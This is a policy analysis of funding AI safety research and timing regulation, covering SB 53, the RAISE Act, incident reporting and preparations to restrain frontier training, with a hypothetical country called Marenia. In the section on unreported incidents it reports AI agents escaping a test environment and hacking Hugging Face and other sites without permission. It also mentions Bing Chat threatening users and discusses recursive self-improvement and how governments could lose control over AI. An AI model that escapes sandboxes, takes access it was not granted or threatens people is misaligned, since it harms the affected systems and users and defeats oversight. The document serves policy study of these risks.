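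### The comparison with Meta's spending

Meta may spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about $17 million an hour. The table compares that rate with British programmes, using the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| Programme | Budget | Time Meta needs to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 2 hours |
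| Safeguarded AI | £59 million, from 2024 to 2027 | 5 hours |
| Extra money for AISI | £120 million | 10 hours |
| AISI's earlier plan | £240 million over four years | 19 hours |

Governments on these budgets can't match frontier developers at training models, and they will lose most bidding wars for staff. But the table provides little evidence about safety research, because most of Meta's capital spending goes on data centres and developers do not publish safety budgets to compare with AISI's. The cost of research also depends on the question. The ministry's $15,000 test of discharge letters, for example, would be no better with a far larger budget.

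### What to publish

Publicly funded research should normally be public, because other governments can then check it and use it for free. Test questions for AI models are an exception. If they appear online, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next model's score will mean little. A funder can publish the method and some sample questions but keep the other questions secret.

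It should also hold back details that would help someone make a weapon. Close allies can still share them in private. Canada and Britain may share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance under a partnership they renewed in October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) also commits the two countries to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but not to carrying them out.

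### Conditions on the money and the recombinant DNA guidelines

A grant is a contract, so a government can attach conditions without passing a law. The best-known example comes from American biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they would create a dangerous microbe by accident. Researchers discussed precautions at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, required the researchers it funded to follow guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment and prohibited the most dangerous ones.

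The guidelines soon covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH money for such work, including projects with other funding. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee, and the NIH could withdraw funding if its researchers broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and he lost federal grants as a result.

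This worked because universities needed the money. A university with $100 million in NIH grants would happily pay $200,000 a year for a biosafety committee to protect that funding. A company with no NIH grants had no such funding to lose. Congress considered bills in the late 1970s to extend the rules to industry but passed none. Many companies followed the guidelines anyway, partly to reassure the public, but the NIH couldn't compel them. In 1977, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that made the guidelines binding on everyone doing such research in the city, including companies.

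Frontier developers are in the same position as those companies, but richer. If Marenia offered Meta $50 million a year to accept safety conditions, the payment would equal about 0.03 per cent of Meta's planned capital spending. Meta would accept only if the conditions burdened it very little, and it might well have agreed to such conditions without payment.

Funding conditions have more effect on universities, hospitals, start-ups and testing contractors than on the major AI developers. A funder can require recipients to report incidents, publish disappointing results and protect model weights from theft. It should impose these conditions early, since a start-up that needs $2 million today may not need public money in three years.

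Funding research can also give a government influence over companies that receive none of the money. AISI has gained access to models through its expertise, and research can supply the pass marks that most official testing rules lack. A publicly funded team could work out an acceptable error rate for drug doses, and the health ministry could require the developer to meet it in its next purchasing contract.

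### How research funding goes wrong

Officials may be unable to tell good proposals from bad ones. Hiring expert reviewers helps less than it would in an older science, because the experts disagree about which approaches are promising. A funder probably has this problem if its staff cannot say what result would count against a project, or if none of its projects end early. A funder can support rival approaches, pay in stages and stop funding projects that fail, as ARIA did. AISI's researchers worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans before outside experts judged the plans, but a funder can do this only if it has its own researchers.

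Safety research can speed up the development of more capable AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI from human judgements of its behaviour, partly for safety reasons. The method later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. ARIA expects its own work to have a similar effect. It will release its proof tools openly, and Dalrymple said frontier companies could use them to train models that reason better. He called this a "win-win" because such models would also be better at proving software secure.

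He may be right about proofs, because developers have their own reasons to improve mathematical reasoning and would probably do so without ARIA. But a funder could use the same argument to excuse almost any research. It should worry if the main users of a project's results are teams training the next model. Before approving a project, it can ask whether the work would help people control AI more than it would help developers improve AI, and whether a narrower release would keep most of the benefit.

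Academics often lack access to the most important models, so their papers test models that developers have already replaced. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian MPs that about five years ago companies published most of their research, but that they now release very little. The witness wanted independent experts to test the finished model and to learn what data and training methods the developer had used. Credits do not give researchers that information. Researchers can develop interpretability methods on open-weight models, but they still need a developer's permission to find out whether the methods work on the best closed models.

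Good results may also go unused. If no regulator can name a project's paper a year after it ends, the funder either chose the wrong project or failed to publicize the result. A funder can ask a regulator or hospital to co-sponsor each applied project and say in advance how it would use the result. Basic research may not find a use until much later, so the funder should apply this rule to only part of its budget.

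Finally, governments can present spending on industrial policy as spending on safety. The two often appear in the same announcement. Britain's October package included £120 million for AISI and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. In June, Canada promised C$50 million for its safety institute and C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). Both governments listed the sums separately, so neither disguised its industrial spending as safety spending.

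The boundary is less clear inside a programme. ARIA looks for applications of its proof tools that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the most valuable application may not be the one that most reduces danger. Officials should be suspicious when a safety programme reports its success in jobs and new companies. A separate budget line for safety makes the money harder to move quietly and easier to compare with other spending. In *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, the UK government promises £1.6 billion for AI over four years through its main research funder, nearly seven times what AISI was due to receive in the same period.

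### When AI can do the research

ARIA's cancelled competition is relevant to every funder because AI now does much of the work that grants used to pay for. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of biology software on its own, which would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

Suppose a $600,000 grant would produce a new testing tool in three years, but in eighteen months an AI model will be able to build the same tool for $20,000. The grant would be wasted, because the tool would be available sooner without it. If the team could finish in one year, the grant would provide the tool six months earlier, which might be worth the money if the danger is urgent. Funders should therefore prefer short projects when AI is likely to take over the task, and should keep the right to stop longer ones.

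Work on specifications becomes more valuable if AI can write thousands of proofs a day. A computer can check each proof, but a proof shows only that software meets its specification. Someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what people need. Ammann expects human attention to move to these specifications and the assumptions behind them, and ARIA is funding tools that help people examine both.

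Much safety research cannot rely on a proof checker. If an AI model reports that a new training method makes other models more honest, researchers have to test the claim, and they should hesitate to leave the testing to a model from the same developer. Measuring how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory requires novices and a laboratory. AI researchers can use a hospital's error records only if the hospital agrees to share them. A government is well placed to fund this work and to arrange access to the records.

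### A budget of $50 million a year

If Marenia had $50 million a year for foundational research, it could divide the money like this:

| Item | Amount | Share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing team | $15 million | 30% | Sixty staff at $250,000 each, including overheads, to test models, judge proposals and advise regulators |
| Research grants | $12 million | 24% | Thirty a year at $400,000, mainly for measurement and interpretability |
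| Computing power and model access | $10 million | 20% | Lets the staff and grant-holders work on current models |
| Verified software for hospitals and the power grid | $6 million | 12% | Protects Marenians whatever the developers do |
| International research funds | $3 million | 6% | Covers alignment, where Marenia has few experts |
| Fellowships | $2 million | 4% | Trains people whom regulators can later hire |
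| Reserve | $2 million | 4% | Pays for urgent tests and for repeating surprising results |

The testing team gets the largest share because the other items depend on its judgement. It should specialise in something foreign institutes do badly, such as testing medical answers in Marenian. The budget includes nothing for training a frontier model, because a standard training cluster alone would use up 60 to 100 years of the budget.

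A government with better universities that could not hire sixty specialists could halve the team and spend the $7.5 million it saved on grants, though it would depend more on outside reviewers. A government that already had close relations with a developer might need to spend less on model access. The budget shares for verified software and international funds are the easiest to defend, since neither requires Marenia to build a large institution first.

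Marenia would struggle to spend $50 million well in the first year. Canada gave its research programme C$27 million. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. That pace is sensible for a new programme, but a finance ministry may take back unspent money. The Marenian team should ask at the start for permission to carry money over, as Britain's science department allows for some of its programmes. Otherwise it will have to choose between losing the money and funding proposals it would have rejected.

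## Deciding whether research should come before regulation

Marenia could spend its $50 million a year on research and pass no AI rules until the results came in. Many scientists, investors and politicians have recommended that order. Their argument has four premises:

1. Good rules require knowledge that governments do not yet have.
2. Research will supply the knowledge in time.
3. Early rules are hard to undo.
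4. The government will still be able to act later.

If all four are true, the case for doing research first is strong. A government that regulates too soon may be stuck with a rule that burdens useful products and misses the danger, while one that waits loses only some time. But if the research comes too late, or the government has lost its power over the technology by then, waiting has the same result as never regulating.

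### The argument in 2016

President Obama made a mild version of the argument for putting research before regulation in a *Wired* interview. According to extracts from ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, he recommended "a relatively light touch, investing heavily in research". He said the government would need to get more involved as a technology matured, fitting it into existing regulation and making sure the rules reflected widely shared values.

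Obama had large sums in mind. He said the space programme had once cost half a per cent of national output, which would have been about $80 billion a year in 2016, and he guessed that the country was spending less than $1 billion on AI. According to MIT News, he also complained that society's commitment to basic research had weakened.

The US government mostly kept regulation light, but its spending on research never came near Obama's figure. The $3.3 billion it put into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 was about 4 per cent of that amount. Anyone who cites the 2016 plan as a reason to postpone rules should check whether the government is also paying for the research.

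Earlier in 2016, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) challenged the idea that AI policy could wait. It responded to Andrew McAfee of MIT, who thought it "way too early for explicit AI policy", and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who thought it much too early to consider regulation. Brundage and Bryson replied that AI already affected billions of people through search engines and navigation. They added that policy includes much more than restrictions and can matter most in the early stages of a technology. Governments were also already making AI policy through patents, liability law, research grants and rules for drones. A government that waits leaves those policies in place, whether or not they suit AI.

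Brundage and Bryson offer little evidence that early policy matters most, but they show why a government should build expertise early. When drivers reported that their Toyotas were accelerating on their own, the US Department of Transportation had to ask NASA to help investigate the control systems. Brundage and Bryson proposed a federal commission on AI and robotics to bring together some of the missing expertise. They also wanted public funding for research into AI's safety and ethics, which put them closer to Obama than to McAfee.

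The Human Genome Project funded studies of its ethical, legal and social implications, but the common view is that they affected neither policy nor the technical work. Research funded by Marenia could also fail to affect policy if the government gave no official the job of turning the findings into rules.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentioned a British royal commission of the early 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with motor cars. Nobody at that time could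 have written good rules about traffic deaths in the suburbs, and taking away people's cars became difficult once they lived there.

Marenia's hospitals could go through the same stages with an AI assistant for discharge letters. In the first year, the health ministry could drop the assistant within a week, but would have few errors to learn from. Five years later, the ministry might have thousands of recorded errors but find the assistant hard to drop because no staff still wrote letters.

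The dilemma applies when a government starts with control and gradually loses it. Marenia is in that position with its own hospitals, but it has never had much control over how frontier developers train their models. It therefore has more to lose by waiting to regulate AI applications than by waiting to regulate the models themselves.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That helps with a purchasing contract, which a ministry can rewrite when it expires, but it is less useful against a harm that nobody can reverse, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights.

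### What a government needs to know first

Some rules require more knowledge than others. A law against releasing any model that could seriously help somebody make a biological weapon needs a reliable test and a pass mark. Most official testing rules in the survey by Schwab and colleagues have no pass mark, largely because the science is immature. A law that makes a developer tell the government when its AI agent breaks into someone else's computer needs neither a test nor a pass mark.

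In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) base their argument on a similar distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient, for example, is substantive, while a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule can produce the missing knowledge.

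Thresholds based on computation are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A ban that relies on such a threshold may keep a harmless model off the market, while a registration rule that relies on one will at worst make a few companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Requiring an independent risk assessment before release is a process rule, but if the assessment takes three months, the developer loses three months of sales. Officials should therefore ask how much a rule would cost if it proved mistaken, whatever its type.

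### Whether research arrives in time

Research can answer some questions quickly. Marenia's ministry would need about 150 hours of doctors' time to find out whether an assistant invents a drug dose in more than one letter in 1,000. It would be unwise to decide without asking a question like that, or to postpone the decision for years over it. But nobody can say when researchers will know how to keep a much more capable model under human control.

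Frontier AI is also changing too fast for most research programmes to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on California's Senate Bill 53, reports that risks that had been hypothetical were documented in the year after the law passed, as models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. A three-year research grant awarded the day the governor signed the law would still have had nearly two years left.

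The companies also hold much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and managerial choices that led to it. Outside researchers could study the chatbot's replies but not what caused the threats. More research funding would not have helped them much unless Microsoft had been required to disclose that information.

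Some companies may not have the evidence, because lawyers commonly advise them not to write down the dangers of their products. A plaintiff who obtains an engineer's worried email can use it in court. A legal duty to document risks removes the advantage of leaving them unrecorded, and a court could then compare different developers' documents.

A clean record can also mislead, because a few years without an accident provide almost no evidence about the risk of rare, very large harms. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. By the method used for car deaths, nine successes in a row are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

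### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The dispute grew out of an earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying California's approach should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

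Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. This is a sensible test for a restriction, because restricting a model achieves little if criminals can already get the same help from a search engine. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

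Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Researchers can easily detect when a model insults an ethnic group, for example, but struggle to detect when it describes the group's members slightly less favourably. Industry also employs or funds many of the researchers. A government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to neglect dangers that companies don't disclose or researchers rarely study.

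Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which exaggerated scientific doubt for decades to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five members of Bommasani's group had industry affiliations that the group's article did not list.

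The comparison should make officials suspicious of a company that asks for more studies but refuses to share its data. It does not show that any particular request for evidence is insincere or wrong. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company can still be right that a proposed ban would do no good.

The more useful part of their reply is a list of 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these when they wrote and the United States only one, a government institute. They expected two objections:

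- The measures would burden developers. They answered that the leading companies had already promised to do much of this voluntarily.
- The information would lead to stricter rules later. They answered that if it did, the reason would be that the evidence had persuaded people.

The second answer is fair if reports include the number of uses, so that legislators can judge whether the error count is high.

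The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani's group opposed committing to strong measures without strong evidence, and Casper and colleagues mostly wanted measures that commit a government to little. Bommasani and another member of the group, Fei-Fei Li, later helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose "trust but verify" approach became the basis for Senate Bill 53. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what a model can do.

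### What two reporting laws have produced

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are the best-known attempts to regulate frontier developers in a way that produces evidence.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
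| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Optional | Optional |

Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only a few models were above that threshold when the law passed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also normally send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using models inside the company every three months, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This last duty could be the most valuable, because outsiders know least about internal use.

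According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law only requires developers to describe whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It does not specify how safe a model has to be. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements.

The public has learned almost nothing from the incident reports. The law exempts them from public-records requests, and the emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Nobody outside the government can say how many reports it has received. New York's law has not yet taken effect, so it has produced no reports.

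#### Serious incidents that nobody had to report

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local, reports that California decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The article also lists other break-ins by systems from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that the law did not cover.

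The gap is in the law's definition of an incident. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Legislators narrowed the definition late in the process, after lobbying by the technology industry. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the change before the law took effect. Governments need to hear about break-ins that injure nobody, because they can then respond before anyone is hurt.

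The EU has a similar problem. In May 2026, an incident involving OpenAI's AI affected RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and OpenAI did not report it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this partly to uncertainty about the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

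Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether people can report anonymously and what happens afterwards. Another is how far a risk has to develop before a report is due, which California got wrong. Marenia could avoid California's mistake by requiring a report whenever an AI system gains access it should not have, even if it does no damage.

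California used its other powers. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News (2026), *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it in November over the Hugging Face attack, which he blames on a lack of safeguards (Lecher (2026), *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI itself had asked California in August to expand the law's safeguards (Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

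SB 53 has therefore produced published frameworks and an office to receive reports, but little public evidence about incidents. This is evidence against the law's definition of an incident more than against reporting laws in general. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, still considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi wants California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

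### Early rules and late ones

Some early rules have been fairly easy to change. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1978, two years after issuing them, as experiments failed to produce the microbes scientists had feared. But the guidelines were conditions on grants, which the agency could revise without a vote in Congress. AI100's warning that codified rules are hard to adapt applies better to statutes than to conditions like these.

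California is already planning to revise its SB 53 statute. In November 2026, less than eleven months after the law took effect, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing from training onwards. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

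This shows that legislators can build on a modest early rule, but a bad one may be hard to remove. Companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to pay too, and officials whose jobs depend on the rule may defend it.

The recommendations also affect whether governments can act later. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 for lack of evidence, and two years later he backed a shutdown power much like the one he had rejected. As recently as June 2026, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that such powers had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included one, but the incidents changed that within months.

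California was fortunate that its warnings came from break-ins and not from a disaster. Its recommendations are still not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide what happens to them. Congress could override the state first. A middle power is in a weaker position because it never had California's authority over the developers, and it can lose even its power over local uses of AI as hospitals and firms come to depend on the technology.

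### A worked comparison of acting and waiting

Suppose Marenia's hospitals want AI agents to manage medicine orders, and nobody knows whether the agents make dangerous errors that nurses would miss. The numbers are invented. There is a 50% chance that the agents do make such errors, in which case the errors will cause 100 units of harm. Requiring a pharmacist to approve every order costs 30 units and reduces the harm to 20.

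The government could instead wait for research that will settle the question. If the risk is real, patients will suffer 8 units of harm that the rule would have prevented during the wait. The government may also lose the power to impose the rule in that time, with probability *q*, perhaps because the hospitals have dismissed their pharmacists.

| Choice | Cost if the risk is real | Cost if it is not | Average |
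|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Never regulate | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait, and keep the power to regulate | 8 + 30 + 20 = 58 | 0 | 29 |
| Wait, and lose the power | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The average cost of waiting combines the last two rows:

29 × (1 − *q*) + 50 × *q* = 29 + 21*q*

Waiting is better than regulating now if 29 + 21*q* is less than 40, that is, if *q* is below about 0.52. Waiting can save money because the government avoids paying for a rule it turns out not to need. If *q* is 0.7, however, waiting costs 43.7, and the government should regulate now.

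A third option is to wait but require hospitals to report every medicine error that involves an agent. Suppose this costs 3 units. To recognise the errors, hospitals have to keep some pharmacists, so *q* falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The total cost is 3 + 29 + (21 × 0.3) = 38.3, which is less than the cost of regulating now or of waiting without required reports.

The margin over regulating now is only 1.7 units, so small changes can reverse the result. Each row below changes only one assumption.

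| Assumption | Value in the example | Regulating now is cheaper than reporting first if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the risk is real | 0.5 | Above 0.53 |
| Cost of the pharmacist rule | 30 | Below 27 |
| Avoidable harm during the wait | 8 | Above 13 |
| Chance of losing the power, with reporting | 0.3 | Above 0.38 |
| Chance that research settles the question | 1 | Below 0.84 |
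| Savings from repealing an unnecessary rule | 0 | Above 3.4 |

The last two rows weaken the research-first argument most. The example assumes that research always gives a clear answer, which is optimistic for AI safety. If research gives no clear answer, the government in the example imposes the rule anyway, after a delay that gained it nothing. The example also assumes that repealing an unnecessary rule saves nothing. If repeal would save even 4 of the 30 units, regulating now becomes the cheapest choice.

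The design of the reporting rule also matters. If the rule defines errors so narrowly that hospitals report nothing and dismiss their pharmacists anyway, *q* stays at 0.7 and the total rises to 46.7, which is worse than waiting without any rule. If the reports instead speed up the research and halve the harm during the wait, the total falls to 36.9.

Averages also don't show the worst outcome. Regulating now never leads to a loss of more than 50 units. Waiting with a reporting rule has a 15 per cent chance of a 103-unit loss, which occurs if the risk is real and the government still loses its power. An official who could not accept that chance would have reason to regulate now, despite the slightly higher average loss.

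### Which rules can wait

Rules that depend on a precise measurement can usually wait for research. They include pass marks for dangerous capabilities, bans on particular training methods, and California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, which someone would first have to define and measure. A legislature can still grant the power now to set such a limit later. Marenia has little reason to hurry with these rules, since it could not enforce most of them against foreign developers.

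Rules against irreversible harms should not wait for research. A developer cannot easily remove patients' records from a trained model, so the first contract should ban training on them. It should also give the hospital the right to suspend the model and the duty to keep a working alternative. Both are easier to arrange before the hospital depends on the model, and they are worth having even if the model proves safe, because the supplier can withdraw it for other reasons.

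Some rules help the research, and a government should adopt them while it funds that research. The most useful rules require counts of how often people use a system, incident reports that include near misses, access for independent testers, and protection for employees who report dangers. Marenia's health ministry can put the first three into its purchasing contracts. It can then give the incident reports to its testing team, whose findings would show whether the pharmacist rule is worth 30 units.

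## Keeping stronger measures possible later

In the hospital example, waiting made sense only if the hospitals kept enough pharmacists to impose the rule later. Restricting frontier AI models also depends on things a government can lose, such as knowledge of where the largest computing sites are. A government that cannot or will not restrict these models now still has to decide how much to spend on being able to do so later.

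### How governments could lose the option

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they should. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. His test case is a regime able to stop all frontier training. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let rivals check their compliance.

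People could keep using existing models. Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to detect than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch small computers as well as huge sites.

He lists 15 ways to lose the option and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
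|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cheating on chip monitoring | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production | None |
| Weaker limits on training | None | Training across many small sites; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that runs without human help |
| Politics | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | None |

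Smuggled chips are hard to trace because they leave few formal records. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but even a small untracked share could eventually be enough for a dangerous training run.

Small sites matter more as training requires less computation. The computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, depending on the estimate. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and inspectors can find any site with more than 100. The model could be trained at a site too small for them to find after about six years at the slower rate, or 20 months at the faster one. Better chips would shorten both periods.

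Released models are the hardest problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a developer that never releases a model makes many copies of it during training, and nobody knows how the developer could prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all.

Barnett is more hopeful that states that refuse AI inspections today might change their minds, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Dependence on AI is harder to undo, because voters and investors would immediately notice the losses from restraint.

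These ratings are one researcher's judgement. Barnett also accepts that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That argument could justify almost any early measure, so it works best for measures that require little sacrifice. Most of his own recommendations are of this kind, since they concern monitoring and diplomacy and would not halt anything now.

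A halt also goes further than many governments want. Slowing or steering training would need much of the same monitoring as a halt, but a reporting requirement would not.

### Six preparatory steps

Host governments can prepare to restrain the developers themselves. Other governments can prepare to control what happens on their own territory.

| Step | Any government | Host government only |
|---|---|---|
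| Hire technical staff | Test available models and advise regulators | Place staff inside developers |
| Secure reporting channels | Put reporting duties in contracts; protect local whistleblowers | Impose duties on developers at home; protect their employees |
| Record computing sites | Register large sites on its territory | Require chip designers at home to record their buyers |
| Improve security | Set conditions for local data centres | Set standards for developers' headquarters and laboratories |
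| Draft emergency powers | Suspend a model's use in local services | Delay a release or stop training at home |
| Agree on triggers | Tie evidence to local measures | Tie evidence to limits on developers |

Technical staff come first because the other steps depend on them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluation body, or about $457,000 per post. Money alone may not fill the posts, as America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes hiring problems partly to the low prestige of government jobs. A government can usually start hiring under its existing budget and employment laws, though it may need a new law to pay specialists more. The sixty testers in Marenia's research budget would cover most of this step.

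Reporting channels can require little effort. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models regularly send the Commerce Department their safety test results and details of their security. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, and some conservatives disputed that use of the act. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A statute would give reporting requirements a firmer basis.

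Whistleblowers also need a law to protect them. California's SB 53 gives its whistleblower protections only to employees who assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would cover "substantial and specific" dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Marenia cannot protect an engineer in San Francisco, but it can protect employees of its own hospitals and software companies and give them a secure way to contact the testing team.

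Even a middle power without a frontier developer could benefit from a register of computing sites, because it may host a training run without knowing it. The White House says that China's Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on American chips in Thailand, which it used through a cloud service, according to the Institute for Progress.

Marenia could start with electricity connections, since its energy law already requires large users to apply for them. A register that starts at one megawatt would include sites with roughly 550 to 770 chips, assuming they use power at the same rate as a frontier cluster. Factories above the limit would have to fill in a short form saying they train no AI. Barnett would go further and discourage sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. That would make chips easier to track, but it would also leave hospitals more dependent on foreign cloud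 companies.

Security matters because a government can no longer control a model once a thief has copied its weights. Winter and Bullock want the US government to publish detailed security standards and make them a condition of grants and contracts, as the Pentagon already does for cybersecurity. The Institute for Progress also wants a secure government data centre and cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a larger one. Even that would not give complete protection, since RAND, quoted in Anthropic (2026), considers stopping the most capable states "currently not possible". Marenia can put security conditions in the permit of any data centre that would hold a developer's weights.

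Emergency powers are easy to draft, but finding a legal basis for them is harder. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that in the United States they have to come from Congress, and that blocking an open model's release, or access to a hosted one, would be a "prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts are very suspicious of such bans.

Marenia's parliament could pass a narrower law that lets the health minister suspend the use of a model in public hospitals. The minister would have to publish the reasons, a court could review them within five days, and the order would expire after 30 days unless parliament renewed it. Lawyers could draft this law in a few months, but they may have only a weekend if the government waits for a crisis.

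### From an observation to a decision

The last step is to agree on what evidence would justify using these powers. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Under an if-then commitment, a developer must delay a model that has a certain capability until certain protections are in place. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can both agree to this, since the second group expects the only burden to be testing for the capability.

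Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, gives an example of an if-then commitment in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that determined users cannot obtain such advice and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not even store the model.

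The ideal test would ask novices to make a biological weapon, with and without the model's help, which is out of the question. Researchers can instead give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, or ask the model questions about biology. Those questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near.

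#### A trigger for Marenia's hospitals

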